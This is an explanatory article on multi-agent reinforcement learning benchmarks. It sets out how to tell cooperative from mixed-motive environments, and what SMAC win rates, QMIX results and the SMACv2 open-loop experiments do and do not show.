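# Cooperative and mixed-motive benchmarks for multi-agent learning: what SMAC leaves untested and how to evaluate both

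## Cooperative and mixed-motive environments

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is the branch of machine learning in which several decision-makers learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers compare MARL methods on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with agreed scoring. In some benchmarks, all the learners share one reward. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), for example, they control a team of army units fighting a scripted enemy. Others, such as Melting Pot, give each learner its own reward, so one may do well at another's expense. The two kinds pose different problems, so a method that does well on the first may not do well on the second.

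### Agents, rewards and returns

The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) introduces the subject with three robots collecting apples on a grid. Each robot and each apple has a skill level. Robots can pick up an apple only when they are next to it and their combined levels are at least as high as the apple's, so a robot whose level is lower than the apple's has to wait for help.

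Each robot has its own agent, the decision-maker that controls it. At every time step, the agent receives an observation of all or part of the grid, depending on the version. It then picks one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, try to collect, or do nothing. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. Once all three agents have acted, the grid changes and each agent receives a reward, a single number. The episode ends when no apples remain or time runs out. An agent's return is its total reward over the episode, and learning means changing the policy to increase the return.

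A single controller could steer all three robots, but it would have to choose among 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of actions at every step, and each additional robot multiplies that number by six. A central controller is also impossible in some applications, such as city driving, where each car has to act on its own observations.

The rules so far don't specify which agents are rewarded when an apple is collected. If every agent receives +1 whenever any robot collects one, no agent has a reason to care which robot gets there first. In Albrecht and colleagues' implementation, only the robots that took part in the collection receive a reward. Each agent then has a reason to rush to the small apples ahead of the others, but it still needs their help to collect the big ones. The grid, the robots and the six actions are the same in both versions, so changing the reward function is enough to add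 a conflict of interest to a coordination problem.

### The two formal models

The general model for such scenes is the partially observable stochastic game (POSG), which some papers call a partially observable Markov game. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) credits it to Hansen and colleagues, writing in 2004. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, defines it as a list of nine things:

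G = (N, S, {Aᵢ}, {Oᵢ}, T, Z, {Rᵢ}, γ, b₀)

N is the set of agents and S the set of states the environment can be in, with b₀ giving the probabilities of the starting state. Agent i has a set of actions Aᵢ and a set of possible observations Oᵢ. T gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the joint action, meaning what all the agents do at once. Z gives the probability of each combination of observations that the agents may then receive. Rᵢ(s, a, s′) is the reward to agent i when the joint action a takes the environment from state s to state s′. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Agent i's policy πᵢ turns its own history of observations and actions into probabilities over its next action, and the agent tries to maximise its expected discounted return:

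Vᵢ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

The π on the left stands for the policies of all agents. Agent i controls only its own, so its return also depends on the other agents' choices.

If every agent can see the full state, the model needs no separate observations and is called a stochastic game, or Markov game. *Multi-Agent Informational Learning Processes* (2020) traces that model to Shapley in 1953. A general-sum game places no restriction on how the agents' rewards relate to one another.

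The decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP) is a POSG with one extra condition:

R₁ = R₂ = … = Rₙ = R

The agents see different things and act separately, but they all receive the same reward at every step. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) use this model for SMAC in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*. Because the agents share a reward, there is a joint policy that is best for all of them. This is usually not true when their rewards differ, since what is best for one agent may be bad for another.

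A shared reward does not make a problem easy. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, a victim is behind one of two doors, and each of two rescuers gets a private signal that is right 80% of the time. The team scores 10 if both enter the right door and −10 if both enter the wrong one. If the team scores −2 for splitting up, the rescuers do best to follow their signals, for an expected score of 5.36. If it scores −20 for splitting up, following the signals yields an expected score of −0.4, and the rescuers do better to ignore them and always enter the same door, for an expected score of 0. Because the rescuers have the same goal in both cases, the difficulty comes entirely from neither knowing what the other has seen.

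### Cooperative, zero-sum and mixed-motive games

A game is fully cooperative when all agents have the same reward function, as in a Dec-POMDP. It is zero-sum when the rewards add up to zero at every step, so that with two agents one's gain is the other's loss, as in chess. Mixed-motive games lie between the two. *VS-BENCH* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, defines them as games whose rewards are neither identical nor zero-sum.

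Defining a mixed-motive game as one whose rewards are neither identical nor zero-sum is slightly too broad. If one agent always receives exactly twice what the other receives, the rewards fit that definition, yet both agents rank every outcome the same way and have no conflict. A more useful definition requires interests that partly agree and partly conflict. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a football team. Players who care only about winning can trust each other to pass when passing is the better choice. If players also receive a personal bonus for each goal they score, one in a good position may shoot when a pass would have served the team better.

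The bonus roughly aligns each player's interests with winning. Du and colleagues then imagine that the opposing manager offers a far larger sum to the first player who scores an own goal. Each player's best choice is now bad for the team, and if they all act on it, they lose the match. This is a social dilemma, a mixed-motive situation in which each agent gains by defecting, but all do worse if all defect.

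### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The smallest social dilemma has two players, A and B, who each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other does. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is A's best response either way, and B's too, because the table is symmetric.

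A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The only one in this game is mutual defection, which gives the two players a total of 2. Mutual cooperation is the social optimum, with the highest total, 6, but it is not an equilibrium because either player could gain 2 by switching to defection. As Garrido-Merchán remarks, a designer who asks for agents that reach equilibrium in this game has asked for the total of 2, perhaps without noticing. If the players meet repeatedly and can react to earlier choices, cooperation can be an equilibrium, because defecting now may lead to lower rewards later.

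Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, state the general conditions for a two-player dilemma. They write R for the payoff of mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator (the temptation) and S for cooperating with a defector (the sucker's payoff). The game is a social dilemma when

- R > P and R > S,
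- 2R > T + S, so that cooperating together beats taking turns at exploiting each other, and
- T > R, which they call greed, or P > S, which they call fear, or both.

The payoffs in the table above, R = 3, P = 1, T = 5 and S = 0, meet every condition, including both greed and fear. In Chicken, a player defects only out of greed, and in Stag Hunt only out of fear that the other player will not cooperate.

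In a variant with the same rules, each agent's reward, the number it is trained to increase, is the average of the two payoffs.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| A defects | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 for cooperating and 2.5 for defecting. If B defects, A gets 2.5 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Cooperation is now the best response in both cases, and mutual cooperation is both the only Nash equilibrium and the social optimum, so there is no longer a dilemma. Defecting, which served an agent's own interest under the first table, is a mistake under the second. For the same reason, cooperation under the second table is not evidence that agents would cooperate under the first, where cooperating lowers their own payoff.

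Du and colleagues describe partly shared rewards, which put a weight of 1 − β on an agent's own payoff and β on the group's average. With the numbers above, cooperating with a defector becomes worthwhile once β passes 0.4, but cooperating with a cooperator becomes worthwhile only once β passes 0.8. Between those values the game is a version of Chicken, in which an agent still gains by defecting against a cooperator (greed) but no longer by defecting against a defector (fear).

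The apple-collecting robots have no action marked "defect". In an environment that runs for hundreds of steps, cooperation is a property of a whole policy and often a matter of degree. Leibo and colleagues therefore take one set of policies that count as cooperative and another that count as defecting, and fill the four cells with the long-run returns from each pairing. If these returns satisfy the conditions above, the environment is a sequential social dilemma. Their version assumes that both players face the same payoffs. When payoffs differ between players, *Fairness over Equality* (2026) applies such conditions to each player separately.

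### Independent learning and centralised training

The simplest way to train several agents is independent learning, in which each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm on its own observations and rewards and treats the others as part of the environment. This is sound if the others keep their policies fixed. When they are also learning, each agent's environment keeps changing and the usual guarantees no longer hold. Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which independent learning leads to a poor outcome even with a shared reward. Two agents each choose one of three actions. They receive 10 if both choose the first, 6 if both choose the second, and 4 if both choose the third. Combining the first with the second gives −20, and any other mismatch gives 0. While its partner is still choosing at random, an agent receives an average of −3.33 from the first action, −4.67 from the second and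 1.33 from the third. Both agents therefore settle on the third action and receive 4, although they could have received 10.

Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) addresses this by using more information during training than the agents will have when they act. Typically, a critic uses the full state and all agents' actions to estimate how good a joint action is, while each agent's policy uses only that agent's observations. The critic is not needed after training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls CTDE the dominant approach in cooperative MARL and describes it as a design principle that many algorithms share. CTDE does not change the agents' interests. Du and colleagues note that one critic is enough when the team shares a reward, but that agents with private rewards should each have their own.

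### What a benchmark is for

Samvelyan and colleagues complained in 2019 that most papers on cooperative MARL used one-off toy problems, some of them tuned to the algorithm being tested, which made it hard to tell whether the field was making progress. They chose cooperative tasks partly because evaluating agents in a general-sum game requires deciding which opponents they should face. That reason is fair, but a deployed agent will have to interact with others, and a benchmark that avoids choosing opponents provides no evidence about how those interactions will go.

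The problem arises even when agents' interests agree completely. Suppose two agents each send one of two symbols and score 1 if the symbols match. One training run may settle on "always send 0" and another on "always send 1". Both pairs get a perfect score, but a new pair made of one agent from each run scores 0 every time. Garrido-Merchán concludes more generally that the return from agents trained together is a property of the pair and gives little information about either agent individually. A result generalises to new partners when a policy still performs well with co-players it did not train with.

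Cooperating with an unfamiliar partner is harder when motives are mixed, because the partner may have different goals. According to Du and colleagues, an agent must both cooperate with partners who reciprocate and resist those who try to exploit it. Agents in a team with a shared reward get no practice in telling these partners apart.

Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, observe that MARL benchmarks have covered mixed-motive settings less systematically than cooperative or competitive ones, although supply chains, joint ventures and open-source coalitions all have this structure. Pant and Yu are promoting their own mixed-motive benchmark, but their examples are hard to dispute. Papers still readily refer to "multi-agent" ability in general. Evaluators therefore need to work out which tests, rewards and co-players would justify such a broad claim.

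## Checking whether a benchmark contains a conflict of interest

A benchmark's theme is a poor guide to whether its agents have conflicting interests. StarCraft is a war game, yet the learning agents in SMAC have nothing to fight over among themselves. Overcooked is about two cooks helping each other, and it acquires a conflict as soon as each cook has to pay for its own walking. Four questions settle most cases:

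1. Which players learn, and which follow a script?
2. What reward does each learner receive?
3. Does any available action raise one learner's return while lowering another's?
4. Do such actions come up in ordinary play?

### Who learns, and for what reward

A player counts as a learner if training changes its policy. A player with a fixed policy is part of the learners' environment, in an exact sense. Write a for the learners' joint action, b for the fixed players' joint action, and μ(b | s) for the probability that the fixed players choose b in state s. The learners then face the transition rule

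T′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b μ(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

in which the fixed players no longer appear as decision-makers. The same averaging works for the rewards. If a script reacts to earlier events, its memory has to be part of the state. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, use this step to define their tests. They put fixed, pre-trained players into a small multi-player world and treat what remains as a game among the agents under test.

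In the chase game Tag, whether the learning agents have a conflict of interest depends on which agents learn. According to Farama's *Simple Tag*, the game's documentation page, a fast runner loses 10 for each collision with a chaser, and the slower chasers gain 10. If the runner learns, its interests conflict with the chasers'. In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the runner first, froze it, and then trained two chasers. The chase works as before, but the only agents still learning are on the same side.

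Strictly speaking, a Melting Pot test with one new agent among seven fixed co-players has no conflict of interest, because there is no second learner. However, the world's rules still give the co-players payoffs, and Leibo and colleagues propose measuring those payoffs to see whether newcomers do harm. It therefore makes sense to classify a Melting Pot world by its training version, where every player learns, and to note whether the rules give a fixed player any payoff.

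Rewards are best read from the code. The documentation for Tag doesn't make clear whether all the chasers receive the 10 points for a catch or only the one that made contact, which would make them rivals. Qu and colleagues describe the reward as shared. Farama's *Source code for pettingzoo.mpe.simple_tag.simple_tag* gives the formula for a penalty on runners that leave the area. The penalty starts when a coordinate passes 0.9, reaches 1 at the boundary and is capped at 10. No chaser gains what the runner loses this way, so Tag with a learning runner is not zero-sum. It would count as mixed-motive if the term meant only "neither identical nor zero-sum", although the runner and chasers have almost no interests in common.

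Agents with the same reward formula can still have different interests. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report on failures among interacting AI systems, contrasts two rivals who each want a prize only one can win with two teammates who win or lose together. The rivals' goals are symmetric, but only the teammates have identical preferences over outcomes.

### Finding the conflict

The third question concerns returns over a whole episode, because an action that lowers an agent's reward now may raise it later. The question can still miss conflicts that do not show up in any single action. In an example from Qu and colleagues, two players each decide whether to work. Both receive 1 if at least one of them works, and working reduces the worker's reward by 0.4. If both work, each ends up with 0.6. If B then stops, B rises to 1 and A stays at 0.6. No change by one player helps that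 player and hurts the other, but they still disagree about who should work, because each prefers that only the other does. So if no single action qualifies, an evaluator should also check whether two learners rank any two outcomes in opposite order.

For the environment to be mixed-motive and not simply competitive, some change must also raise the returns of both learners.

The fourth question is needed because a reward function can allow a conflict that the map never produces. Suppose each apple-collecting robot is rewarded only for apples it helps to collect, but every apple is so heavy that it takes all three robots to collect it. No robot can then get an apple ahead of the others, so the private rewards make little difference. In Clean Up, one of the Melting Pot worlds, the conflict is constant. Berries grow only while the river is clean enough, but agents are rewarded only for harvesting,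 and cleaning takes time away from harvesting.

Leibo and colleagues provide some evidence that trained agents run into this conflict. To estimate the best attainable score in each test, they trained "exploiters", agents that learned directly on the test for up to a billion steps and maximised only their own return. In Clean Up, the exploiters did not always achieve the highest score, which the researchers attributed to selfishness in a game that requires cooperation. A check that takes less compute is to take a trained group, replace one policy with a version that skips the work that lowers its own return, and compare all the agents' returns.

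The size of the conflict matters as well as its frequency. Two self-driving cars on the same road have slightly different goals, but *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* treats their interests as nearly identical, since each would lose far more in a collision than it could gain from a risky overtaking manoeuvre.

### SMAC under the four questions

Samvelyan and colleagues give each allied unit its own learning agent and leave the enemy to StarCraft's built-in AI, whose hand-written rules order an attack at the start of each episode. The scenario with 27 marines against 30 has 27 learners and no other players with interests. The scripted army is part of the transition rule, like the terrain, because the environment does not reward it for winning and it would follow the same rules however often it lost.

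SMAC gives all learners the same reward at every step under any of its scoring rules. Equal rewards at every step add up to equal expected returns, which answers the third question: Vᵢ(π) = Vⱼ(π) for any joint policy π and any two learners i and j.

Let agent i alone change its policy, and call the new joint policy π′. If the change raises i's return, so that Vᵢ(π′) > Vᵢ(π), then

Vⱼ(π′) = Vᵢ(π′) > Vᵢ(π) = Vⱼ(π).

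Agent j also gains exactly the same amount. The same holds when several agents change their policies at once, so no two learners can rank any two outcomes in opposite order. The fourth question does not apply, because there is no conflict to come up in ordinary play.

All agents in SMAC share the same reward, so none can gain by leaving the work to its teammates or by exploiting them. Punishment means accepting a loss to lower another agent's return. In SMAC, an agent that lowered a teammate's return would lower its own equally, and there would be no selfish conduct to deter. Bargaining requires at least two outcomes that the parties rank differently, and SMAC has none.

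In the corridor scenario, for example, six allied Zealots face 24 Zerglings and have to block a narrow passage together. If each Zealot's reward depended on its own survival, each would have a reason to stand at the back and let the others take the damage. Under the team reward, a Zealot that dies early in a winning battle gets the same return as one that survives. The Zealots therefore have no conflict of interest, although they may find it hard to learn who should stand where.

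Pant and Yu also classify SMAC and its successor SMACv2 as fully cooperative, with a team playing against a script. But the proof depends on the reward used in training. If a researcher rewards each unit for its own kills to speed up learning, the units have a reason to compete for the last shot, even if the final score is still the team's win rate. The researcher then needs to ask the four questions again for that version.

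SMAC's shared reward suits the problems Samvelyan and colleagues had in mind, in which a single user manages a distributed system and sets one overall goal. It is a poor model of agents that belong to different owners.

### The same act under two rewards

A public good is something that benefits everyone in a group, whoever paid for it. Suppose two players, A and B, can each contribute 10 or withhold it. Every contribution of 10 adds 16 to a pot, which the players split equally. If only A contributes, each player receives 8 from the pot. A has paid 10 and is left with −2, while B has +8. The full payoffs, with A's first, are:

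| | B contributes | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A contributes | 6, 6 | −2, 8 |
| A withholds | 8, −2 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, contributing leaves A 2 worse off and B 8 better off. If each player's reward is its own payoff, this is another Prisoner's Dilemma, and each does best by withholding. A player that withholds while the other contributes is a free rider, collecting 8 without contributing anything.

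Now suppose the rules of the game stay the same, but each agent's reward is the average of the two payoffs, as in the variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A's contribution then raises the average from 0 to (−2 + 8) / 2 = 3 if B does not contribute, and from 3 to 6 if B does, so A gains 3 by contributing in either case.

More generally, suppose each of n players can contribute c, and each contribution adds m × c to the pot. Contributing changes the player's own payoff by mc/n − c, which is negative when m is less than n. It changes the group's average payoff by (m − 1)c/n, which is positive when m is greater than 1. So when m is between 1 and n, as in the example (m = 1.6, n = 2), a player earns a higher private reward by withholding, even though contributing would raise the average reward.

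Pant and Yu build this switch into their benchmark, which can turn the same payoffs into a private reward, an average reward, or one that gives partners' payoffs some intermediate weight. An evaluator therefore cannot tell from a benchmark's rules alone whether it is cooperative or mixed-motive. Xu and colleagues list Overcooked as cooperative, which is correct for a version in which both cooks receive the same reward. In Qu and colleagues' version, both cooks receive 1 when either picks up an onion and 10 when either delivers one to the pot, but each loses 0.2 for its own moves and 2 for collisions. A cook whose partner will deliver the onions anyway can avoid the movement penalty by staying still and still receive the delivery reward.

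### Failures that a shared reward leaves in place

Agents with identical interests can still fail to coordinate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls this miscoordination and reserves "conflict" for failures among agents with different goals. A common cause of miscoordination is incompatible conventions, as with the agents that had learned to send different symbols. Melting Pot's Pure Coordination world poses the same problem with colours.

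Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Qu and colleagues trained separate teams on a small version with three colours and three ranks. When they mixed agents from different training runs, scores fell sharply for the standard learning method, probably because each team had developed its own code for hints. None of these codes benefits one player at another's expense, and every player would do better if they all used the same one.

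### Lazy agents and free riders

The failure that is hardest to classify is an agent that does nothing while its teammates work. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes such "lazy agents" in teams with a single shared reward. Once one agent has learned something useful, the other agent's experiments get in its way and lower the team's reward, so the other agent learns to stop experimenting. The paper compares this to a two-player football team in which the weaker player learns not to shoot.

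For example, suppose the stronger player scores from 40% of shots and the weaker from 10%, though the weaker could reach 50% with practice. For now, each shot the weaker player takes instead of passing lowers the team's score by 0.3 goals on average. The learning algorithm therefore discourages it from shooting, so it never gets the practice that would make it the better striker. The weaker player doesn't benefit from this, because both players are rewarded for the same goal count.

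A related difficulty is credit assignment, or working out whose actions produced a reward. Du and colleagues explain that agents in a team cannot determine exactly how much they contributed to the joint reward, and that some may become complacent as a result. The problem grows with team size. In the public-goods game, one contribution raises the average by 3 with two players but by only 0.6 with ten, and an agent has to detect that change while the other nine are also changing their behavior.

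Sunehag and colleagues' remedy was to improve the learning and leave the reward alone. Their network estimates the value of a joint action as a sum of one term per agent,

Q(h₁, …, hₙ, a₁, …, aₙ) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ),

where hᵢ is what agent i has observed and done so far. Training adjusts the sum to fit the team's reward, and in the process each agent gets an estimate of what its own actions are worth. In a range of two-player maze tasks, this worked much better than either a single central learner or fully independent ones. Since every method was optimising the same team reward, a difference in interests cannot explain the difference in results.

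*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides an even clearer case. It studies a language-model system in which one agent plans the solution to a mathematics problem and another carries out the steps. Both agents are the same network with different instructions, and the only reward is for the final answer, so neither can gain at the other's expense. After training, the second agent often left its turn blank or copied the plan, and accuracy on a standard set of problems fell from 75.0% to 74.4%. Zhang and colleagues traced part of the cause to the training formula, which divides each conversation's contribution by its number of turns. When two conversations earn the same reward, each turn tends to influence training more in the one with fewer turns, and conversations with an idle agent tend to be short. Removing the division reduced the idling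 but did not end it.

A lazy agent would thus earn more reward by working, but a free rider would not. An evaluator can tell them apart by holding the other agents' policies fixed and searching for a better policy for the idle one. If a more active policy would raise its return, the agent is lazy, and better training should help. If idling is already its best response and its partners would gain from its effort, it is a free rider, and better training will only make it idle more consistently. Under a shared reward, idling can also be the best response because there is nothing useful left to do, as with a third robot sent to lift an apple that needs only two.

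Measures of activity cannot replace this test. *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2023) detects lazy agents by estimating whether an agent's observations have a causal link to the team's reward. Zhang and colleagues block a model's attention to one agent's message and measure how much the next message changes. Either method can show that an agent contributes little, but neither can distinguish a lazy agent from a free rider, because both contribute little.

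The literature does not always distinguish free riding from laziness. In Qu and colleagues' version of Overcooked, agents that learned independently always ended up with one cook standing still while the other worked. Each cook bears its own walking costs, so free riding is a reasonable description, although the idle cook may also have failed to learn that the gain from a second worker would exceed those costs. They also use the term for their Tag chasers, which share one reward. Their formal definition measures free riding by the gap between two players' private costs, but they describe no such costs in Tag, so an idle chaser there is better described as lazy.

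Results from Melting Pot suggest that training agents on a shared reward can reduce free riding but make them lazy. Leibo and colleagues trained some agents on their own rewards and others on the group's average. In Clean Up, where individual rewards encourage free riding, only the agents trained on the average learned to do significantly better than random. In the Chemistry worlds, where players have to keep chains of reactions going together, agents trained on the average learned poorly, and the researchers suspect laziness was the cause.

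## What a win rate against a scripted enemy shows

The agents in SMAC share one reward and have no conflict of interest, so its scores can only be evidence about cooperation. The strength of that evidence depends on what a team has to do to win. On several of the original maps, a team can win by repeating a memorised sequence of moves.

### The battles

In a full game of StarCraft II, players gather resources, construct buildings and raise armies. SMAC keeps only the fighting. Samvelyan and colleagues designed 14 scenarios, or maps, each a battle between two armies already in position. One agent controls each allied unit, and teams range from two agents to 27. Some maps give both sides the same units, such as three Stalkers and five Zealots (two types of soldier). On others the enemy has extra units, and a few maps require a particular trick, such as blocking the passage on the map called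 corridor.

An agent observes the distance, position, health, shield and type of each unit within a radius of nine. It cannot tell a dead teammate from one that is out of sight. The agent can move in four directions, stop, or attack any enemy within a radius of six, so it often has to approach an enemy before it can shoot. It has between 7 and 70 possible actions, depending on the map.

The team earns points equal to the damage it deals, plus 10 for each enemy it kills and 200 for winning the battle. SMAC rescales the points so that a perfect battle is worth about 20. This is a shaped reward, meaning it gives points for progress as well as for the final goal. SMAC also offers a sparse reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but its designers encourage everyone to use the shaped one so that results are comparable.

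The main score is the win rate, the share of battles in which the team kills every enemy before time runs out. A team's win rate can differ considerably from its return. Suppose there are six enemies with 45 health points each. A perfect battle gives a return of 6 × 45 + 6 × 10 + 200 = 530 points before rescaling. A team that always kills five enemies and then loses gets at least 5 × 45 + 5 × 10 = 275 points, or 52% of the maximum, with a win rate of zero.

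In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) compared nine algorithms on 25 shared-reward tasks. They reported returns because the algorithms maximise them, and noted that higher returns did not always mean higher win rates. When three Stalkers faced five Zealots, the highest return was 21.15, slightly above the intended maximum. Zealots' shields recover if nobody attacks them for a while, so a team may be able to earn reward for the same damage more than once. A low win rate can therefore result from the reward rather than the algorithm.

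### The test protocol

Training pauses every 10,000 steps for a test of 32 battles, in which the agents take no exploratory actions. Samvelyan and colleagues repeat the training five times and plot the median run, so one unusually good or bad run does not distort the result. They ask other researchers not to change the maps, time limits or enemy difficulty.

A test of 32 battles is a small sample. Each battle changes the win rate by 3.1 percentage points, and if a team's true win rate is 50%, the measured rate has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 32), or 8.8 points. The median of five runs varies less than a single run. However, the final figures in the 2019 paper are the highest median from about 25 tests over the last 250,000 steps, and the highest of that many noisy results tends to overstate the true win rate. A lead of two or three points on one map is therefore very weak evidence that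 one method is better than another.

### What the teams learn

Focus fire means that several units attack the same enemy until it dies, then move on to the next. Suppose two allied units face two enemies with 10 health points each, and every unit deals one point of damage per second. If each ally attacks a different enemy, both enemies die after ten seconds, having dealt 20 points of damage between them. If both allies attack the same enemy, the first dies after five seconds and the second after ten, so the enemies deal only 15. The allies also have to avoid overkill, which is wasting shots on an enemy that is about to die, and agree on targets without exchanging messages.

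Three Stalkers can beat five Zealots only by kiting, which means making the enemy give chase while staying far enough away to take little damage. They have to keep doing this for at least 100 steps. Samvelyan and colleagues found that agents needed a network with memory to learn kiting well, but that memory made no difference when both sides had the same mix of Stalkers and Zealots.

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge also tests a simple script for the allied side, to check that the maps require more than the most obvious tactic. The script can see the entire map and sends the whole team against the nearest enemy, then the next nearest. It won 90% of battles on one of the easy mirror matches but none on nine of the 14 maps. Learned teams that win on those nine maps have therefore found something better than naive focus fire.

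### Why the enemy follows a script

Samvelyan and colleagues wanted to avoid the question of "which opponents are evaluated against", which has no neutral answer when both teams learn. A team's win rate, W(π, σ), then depends on its own policy π and the opponent's policy σ. Team X may have a higher win rate than team Y against one opponent and a lower one against another, in which case there is no single ranking. With a fixed scripted opponent, the win rate depends only on π, and any laboratory can reproduce it.

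This is an advantage, but it means that every score is measured against the same opponent. A team may win by exploiting predictable patterns in that script, and readers cannot tell from the win rate alone whether it did.

### QMIX and the shared reward

The best method in the 2019 comparison was QMIX, which Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) describe in full in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. It won more than 95% of battles on each of the five easiest maps and was the only method to make real progress on some of the hardest.

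QMIX extends the value-decomposition network (VDN) of Sunehag and colleagues, which estimates the value of a joint action as a sum of one term per agent. In QMIX, each agent's network still estimates a value Qᵢ for each of that agent's actions, based on what the agent has observed and done. A second network, the mixer, combines these into one joint value, Q_tot. The combination need not be a sum, but it has to satisfy

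∂Q_tot / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i,

so the joint value never falls when one agent's own value rises. QMIX guarantees this by allowing the mixer only non-negative weights, which it recalculates from the full state of the battle. If each agent then picks the action with its own highest value, the team as a whole picks the joint action with the highest Q_tot. The agents can therefore act separately after training, without the mixer.

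Training moves Q_tot towards the target

y = r + γ · max Q_tot(next step),

where r is the reward that the team has just received and γ is the discount factor. All learning in the agents' networks comes from the difference between y and Q_tot. There is one r in this formula, and QMIX has no place for a second.

A researcher could still run QMIX on the Prisoner's Dilemma by using the players' total payoff as r, but that would remove the dilemma, just as averaging the payoffs did. If each player keeps its own reward, defecting against a cooperator is good for the defector and bad for the cooperator, and no single joint value can represent both.

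The condition on Q_tot rules out some problems even when the agents share a reward. Rashid and colleagues give two small games in which two agents each choose A or B. The table shows the team's reward.

| | Both choose A | One of each | Both choose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Second game | 2 | 1 | 8 |

In the first game, B is the better choice whatever the other agent does, so QMIX can represent the rewards exactly. VDN cannot, because it adds a separate term for each agent, which would require 0 + 8 to equal 1 + 1. In the second game, each agent does better by matching its partner's choice. QMIX gives each agent only one ranking of its actions at a given moment, so it cannot represent these rewards, although it may still find the best pair of actions.

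Such cases seem to be rare in SMAC. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that SMAC's reward design nearly satisfies QMIX's condition. The paper proposes a method meant to help value-factorization methods escape poor solutions, but it performed only slightly differently from QMIX when six Hydralisks faced eight Zealots. QMIX's success on SMAC is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on tasks where an agent's best action depends on what its teammates are doing at the same moment.

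QMIX's strong SMAC results also do not carry over to some other tasks with a shared reward. In Papoudakis and colleagues' comparison, QMIX was the best method, or statistically tied with the best, on three of five SMAC maps. In a simulated warehouse, where robots receive a reward only for completed deliveries, it learned essentially nothing. With four robots in the smallest warehouse, its return was 0.30, while the best method reached 49.42. The researchers suspect that QMIX needs more frequent rewards to estimate the value of each agent's actions.

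### Teams that ignore the battlefield

By 2022, researchers were reporting near-perfect win rates on most SMAC maps. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) asked whether the teams had to observe the battle at all. A closed-loop policy chooses actions based on what the agent observes, while an open-loop policy ignores the observations and follows a schedule. If a battle always begins the same way and each action always has the same effect, an open-loop policy can do as well as any other, because the agents only need to memorise the best sequence of actions.

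Ellis and colleagues trained both kinds of policy with QMIX and multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO), which improves each policy in small steps and uses a central critic during training. The open-loop agents received only their own identity and the current timestep.

On four maps, including the mirror match of three Stalkers and five Zealots, MAPPO's open-loop teams did as well as its full ones. With 27 marines against 30, they did clearly worse but still won often. On the map where two Colossi face 64 Zerglings, MAPPO's open-loop teams learned nothing, but QMIX's did well. There were only four maps on which neither method found a good open-loop policy:

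- five marines against six
- six Hydralisks against eight Zealots
- three Stalkers and five Zealots against three Stalkers and six Zealots
- corridor

The open-loop agents still had some information about the battle. SMAC tells each agent which actions are available, and an attack is available only if the target is within range. Ellis and colleagues left this information in place, so agents could still use it to pick an enemy within range. Even so, these teams could hardly have won so often if the battles had varied much from one episode to the next. The result shows that ordinary SMAC teams do not need to use their observations on many maps, but not whether they do use them.

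A second experiment tested how much the observations mattered to trained QMIX teams. For each map, the researchers took three trained teams and recorded thousands of battles and QMIX's joint value at each step. They then trained a new network to predict those values with some or all of the battle's features hidden. When everything was hidden, the network could rely only on the passage of time, yet its error peaked at about 15% of the average value and stayed between 5% and 10% for most of the battle.

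This evidence is weaker than the open-loop result, because the open-loop teams had to win. The joint value estimates all the reward still to come, which falls as the battle goes on, so the timestep alone should predict it fairly well. The choice between two actions may decide whether a unit survives even when their values differ by much less than 5%. A network could therefore predict the values closely and still be useless for choosing between actions.

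### What SMACv2 changed

Ellis and colleagues then built SMACv2, which makes memorising a sequence of actions much harder. It draws each team's units at random from three types and randomises their starting positions, so an agent does not know which unit it will control, or where, until the battle begins. In some battles the two armies start in mirrored positions, and in others the enemy surrounds the allied team. SMACv2 also replaces SMAC's uniform sight and attack ranges with ones closer to those in StarCraft II, so different units have to fight differently.

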